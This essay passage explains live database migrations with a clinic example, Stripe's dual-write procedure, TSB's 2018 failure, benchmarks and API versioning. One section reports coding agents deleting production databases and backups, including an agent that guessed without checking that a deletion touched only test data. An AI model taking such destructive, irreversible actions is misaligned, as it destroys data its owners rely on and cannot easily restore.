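A conversion may also need facts that nobody stored. For most of the first clinic's appointments, the agent can look up the clinic's address and attach the Los Angeles time zone. But when the clocks go back, the hour from 01:00 to 02:00 happens twice, so 01:30 could mean either of two moments an hour apart. If the clinic holds video appointments overnight, no rewrite can recover which one a patient booked, because both would have produced the same record. The patient may remember instead, or a payment company may have logged the charge in UTC.

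One ambiguous hour a year is a minor loss compared with what would be missing if the service had overwritten the old time whenever a patient moved an appointment. An owner who later wanted to know how often patients reschedule could start counting at once, but could not recover the past year's figures. The clinic's new form needs more information than the old one, whereas Beck's new form for the insurance transactions needed less.

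### A live migration, step by step

If all the clinics could close for an evening, the agent could shut down the service, convert the records and restart the service, much as Beck did after his users had logged off. Stripe, a payment processor, had to keep its system running. *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes how its engineers moved details about every merchant, such as business names and tax numbers, from two tables into a new one under that constraint. The clinics could follow nearly the same steps.

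| Step | What the clinic does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new form | Creates an empty column for times with zones | Deletes the column |
| 2. Write to both | Saves each new or changed appointment in both columns | Stops writing to the new column |
| 3. Copy old records | Fills the new column for earlier appointments | Clears the column and copies again |
| 4. Compare | Checks that the two columns agree | Corrects the code and repeats the check |
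| 5. Switch reads | Shows times from the new column but still writes to both | Reads from the old column again |
| 6. Remove the old form | Stops writing to the old column and deletes it | Rebuilds the column, or restores a backup and loses later bookings |

The application has to start writing to both columns before the script starts copying existing records. Otherwise, if a patient moved her appointment after the script had passed her record, the new column would keep her old time. Even with the application writing to both columns, the script could read her old time, pause while she changed it, and then overwrite the new time with the old one. The script should therefore fill in only empty entries, and check that each is empty in the same database operation as the write.

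Removing the time zone from each of the clinic's new values and comparing the result with the old value doesn't check whether the zone is right, because the comparison covers only the information both forms contain. If the agent had wrongly labelled every Los Angeles appointment as New York time, a 09:00 appointment would still match its old value. The clinic needs another source, such as its list of addresses, to check the added zones.

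Heaton's team controlled the switch to the new table with a setting they could turn off instantly. While they were writing to both the old columns and the new table, they could go back without losing any data. They could no longer do this once they stopped writing to the old columns and deleted them.

The clinic may lose its easy way back to the old column sooner. When the first New York clinic books a patient for 09:00, the new column holds the time and the zone. The old column can hold either 09:00, which the old pages would treat as Los Angeles time, or 06:00, which would mislead the staff in New York. Reverting would then restore the original mistake for every New York appointment. The owner can avoid this by adding New York only after the new column has worked well for a while.

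Other companies have followed much the same procedure. In 2017, Jacqueline Xu described a migration at Stripe that covered hundreds of millions of subscriptions, according to the summary on Stripe's engineering page. The change let a customer hold several subscriptions instead of one (Willison, *5th November 2023*, 2023). According to danielavornic's notes on Xu's post, *4-Phase Migrations (Dual Writing)*, Stripe read from both the old and new tables for a time and alerted its engineers whenever the results differed. Gusto also wrote to both its old and new tables, and stopped writing to the old one only after moving every read to the new one.

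An agent can do much of this by responding to feedback as it works. A mismatch between two columns is such feedback, like a failing test, and a model can learn the conventional order of the steps from posts like Heaton's. But an agent that follows only its tests has no reason to start with step 2, since converting everything at once would also pass them.

### How long the machines and the waiting take

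Copying takes time however quickly someone writes the script. For a table of 2 billion rows and a copying speed of 5,000 rows a second, the calculation is

2,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days

If a programmer would need two days to write the script and an agent needs ten minutes, the total falls from 6.6 days to 4.6. If the comparison then reveals a mistake that affects every row, copying the data again takes another 4.6 days. In *Backfills should fail in minutes, not days*, Keleher therefore advises trying a large migration on a small part of the data first, and making the copying speed adjustable so that the migration doesn't slow the system for users.

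Sorting the data first can shorten the copying, though. In an account of Stripe's database system, Stripe engineers Jimmy Morzaria and Suraj Narkhede write that they increased write speed tenfold by sorting the data to match how the database arranges it on disk. At that speed, copying the 2 billion rows would take about 11 hours. An agent might well suggest sorting, but the gain comes from understanding the database rather than from producing code faster.

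Users also don't always have to wait for the copying to finish. *Living Databases* (2026) surveys research systems in which the database converts each record when somebody first asks for it. One such system, BullFrog, makes the new form available immediately. But the paper describes schema changes (changes to the structure of stored data) as typically still disruptive and reliant on error-prone, handwritten scripts. Developers respond by making only small changes, and the structure gets worse over time.

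Copying time would hardly matter for the clinics. If 300 clinics each held 100 appointments a day, a year of records would come to about 11 million rows, which would take 37 minutes to copy at 5,000 rows a second.

The other delay comes from waiting to see whether anything breaks. Heaton's team ran the double writing for a few days before relying on it, and waited a few more days after switching the reads. They then searched the code for every use of the old fields and changed each field separately. The code logged any use they had missed, and they removed the old route only after two to seven days with no new log entries.

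Two of the clinic's monthly reports still call the old function, so a week with no logged calls would not have been enough to show that the function was unused. An agent could find these calls by reading the code carefully. If it relied on the log alone, it would have to wait until the end of the month, even if it checked the log every minute.

Suppose a large migration needs 30 days of programming, 4.6 days of copying and 14 days of waiting, for a total of 48.6 days. If an agent does the programming in one day, the total falls to 19.6 days. The whole migration is then only about two and a half times faster, even though the programming is thirty times faster. Labour costs would fall much more, because nobody has to work while a script copies rows. But until the migration is finished, any new feature that uses those records has to work with both the old and new forms.

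Moving data can become routine if a company builds a system for it beforehand. Stripe moved 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) between databases in 2023 without interrupting its service. Its system copies new writes in both directions, so engineers can send traffic back to the old machines if something goes wrong. Switching traffic to the new machines took less than two seconds, and InfoQ's *Stripe's Zero-Downtime Data Movement Platform Migrates Petabytes with Millisecond Traffic Switches* (2025) reports that it now typically takes milliseconds. This follows Fowler's advice to make irreversible decisions reversible. But the system moves records between machines without changing what the records mean, so it would not have supplied the clinic's missing time zones.

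### A bank that could not go back

In April 2018 the British bank TSB, which had 5.2 million customers, moved most of its operations from a system run by Lloyds Banking Group to one built by its Spanish owner, Sabadell. It made the main move over a single weekend. The data migrated successfully, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). But online, mobile and telephone banking started failing almost immediately, and problems affected all 550 branches. Up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

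The immediate causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and code. Companies can often recover from such faults by restoring the previous version, but TSB could not return to the Lloyds system once its data had moved. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) says TSB returned to normal business on 10 December, more than seven months after the move. By the following April, TSB had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress. The two regulators also fined it £48.65 million, and Finextra puts the cost of remediation and compensation at £366 million.

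One missed test had especially serious consequences. The new system ran in two data centres at once, but a few weeks before the move TSB agreed to test only one of them under heavy use. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks that testing both would probably have exposed a fault that later cut off online and mobile banking. TSB's technical staff had considered the risk that the test would disrupt services already running, but not the risk of skipping it. They made the decision informally, without referring it to the board.

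TSB's project replaced an entire system and involved 85 subcontractors, so it is weak evidence of how much work it takes to correct one time format. The regulators also blamed poor planning and supervision. Faster programming might have left more time for tests, which ran until the day before the board met. But comparing every old record with its new copy would have found few problems, because the failure was in the system around the data. Keeping the ability to switch back, as Stripe did, would have required Lloyds to go on accepting TSB's new transactions.

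### Agents with access to production data

Coding agents have already damaged data that people were using. In one case, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

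The request also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same storage volume. The latest backup Crane could recover was three months old, according to a copy of his post on Readwise. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test version of the system. An agent's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, but this one had clearly not checked what it was deleting. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

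Railway eventually recovered all the deleted data, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports on the company's blog. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs.

Fortune (2026) describes a similar accident, which happened while Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the software that managed his servers could not identify which ones were in use. It erased the live system of a separate course site instead of only removing duplicates. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the loss included two and a half years of records and their snapshots, and that Claude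 had advised him against running the two sites on shared infrastructure. Grigorev explains how he recovered the database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Neither agent was redesigning a database, so these cases don't measure how well agents carry out migrations, and two accidents are too few to show how often such accidents happen. But in both cases the agent could delete, within moments, data that its owner could not easily restore. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility and argues that limiting what an agent can access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

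Such limits are harder to apply to a migration, because it has to change production data and, in the last step, delete some of it. The clinic's owner could let the agent write and rehearse the migration on a copy, keep backups the agent can't access, and approve the final deletion personally. These precautions take little time, but someone has to arrange them before anything goes wrong.

### What the benchmarks leave out

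No published benchmark appears to test whether agents can restructure live data while users keep writing to it. The closest benchmarks test parts of this task. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) has 3,275 samples in which a model must recognise or remove redundancy in a database's structure, but it grades the resulting design, not the transfer of records. *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios* (2026) includes tasks on designing a database, creating its tables and writing queries. *MigrationBench* (2025) covers moving programs off an old version of Java.

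More evidence exists on translating code that uses a database. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent carried out 12 migrations of old features in 59 minutes for $50.29. The researchers compared 331 database operations and business rules with the originals and judged 70 per cent of them equivalent.

| Complexity of the feature | Equivalent database operations | Equivalent business rules |
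|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 83% |
| Medium | 77% | 85% |
| High | 51% | 42% |

At about $4 a migration, an owner could afford several attempts at each feature. But in the most complex features, nearly half of the database operations did not match the original. If such code went live, it could save wrong or incomplete records until someone noticed, and a better second attempt at the migration would not repair those records.

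Studies of moves from Oracle's database to PostgreSQL, a free alternative, show that it is hard to tell whether a translation works. An agent in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) produced acceptable results for 91.9 per cent of its tasks, but most were checked only by static checks, which inspect code without running it. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the nearest known example outperformed every system based on a language model. Much of this work is apparently so repetitive that a good score is weak evidence of an agent's judgement.

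Real data also exposes faults that test data does not. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes a business system that a coding agent first built on the platform Replit. The company's developers imported about 241,000 lines of it in July 2026, and many of that version's defects appeared only under production load and with real data. At the clinic, the test records might all contain times in one format, such as 09:00, while the real ones include "9am" and an empty field from a day when the network failed.

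### Interfaces that other people use

A published interface lets other people's programs use a service, such as a web address where an insurer's software can fetch a clinic's appointments. Changing one resembles a live migration, except that customers' programs have to be updated instead of old records, and the clinic cannot edit those programs.

Stripe's engineering page summarises an essay in which Brandur Leach argues that developers can no longer change an interface quickly once even one user depends on it. For example, he found that most of the complaints in a 1994 book about the Unix operating system were still valid more than twenty years later, because so many people had come to rely on how Unix behaved.

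Hyrum's law, which Ayende cites against wholesale rewrites, extends this to undocumented behaviour. Suppose the clinic's interface has always listed appointments in the order patients booked them, though its documentation doesn't mention this. An insurer's program treats the last appointment listed as the newest booking. The redesign sorts the list by appointment time, and the insurer starts processing the wrong visits. The clinic's tests still pass because none of them includes the insurer's program.

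Railway's fix after the PocketOS accident also changed a published interface. Abdelwahab notes that automated scripts had relied on requests taking effect immediately. The 48-hour delay makes deletion much safer, but a script that deletes a volume and expects it to be gone immediately might now fail.

The usual solution is versioning, in which the provider offers a new interface alongside the old one and lets customers choose when to move. Stripe's *Adds the ability to migrate subscriptions to flexible billing mode* (2025) gives a small example. After introducing a new way to calculate invoices and charges for part of a billing period, Stripe added a request that customers could send to move an existing subscription from "classic" to "flexible" mode, rather than switching everyone over.

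Before removing an old version, a provider announces a deprecation period, during which the version still works but customers know that it will end. Inside one company, someone can follow up with the teams still using it. Will Larson, who publishes as lethain, recommends in a set of slides that a team first stop new uses of the old method, then track the remaining ones with tickets, reports and nudges, and finally "finish it yourself". Google's migration of its identifiers suggests that agents greatly reduce the work in that last step. But that step requires access to the other teams' code, and the clinic doesn't have access to the insurer's code.

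### What remains when agents write the migration

Defenders of late redesign can fairly answer that agents could do most of the work Heaton describes. His team searched a large codebase for every use of the old fields, edited unfamiliar code, and tracked down the calls they had missed. An agent could do this in hours. It could also write the code that saves to both columns, the script that copies the data, and the comparisons, which a hurried team might skip. Agents can therefore make a migration safer as well as faster, and an owner who once put up with a bad data model might now decide to change it.

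Agents can help customers too. The clinic's agent could send each insurer updated code for reading the clinic's appointments, or at least precise instructions, and the insurer's agent could apply them. The insurer would still have to test and approve the change and decide when to release it. If it holds medical records, it may have to follow a formal procedure that takes longer than the programming.

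Suppose 200 outside programs use the clinic's old interface, and each month half of the remaining programs move to the new one. After six months, three are left. The interface's owner can cut them off, persuade their developers to switch, or keep the old interface running. An agent could cheaply maintain the old interface by translating each new record into the old format. This would work indefinitely for Los Angeles appointments. But the old format has room only for a clock time, so for a New York appointment the three programs would receive a time without its time zone.
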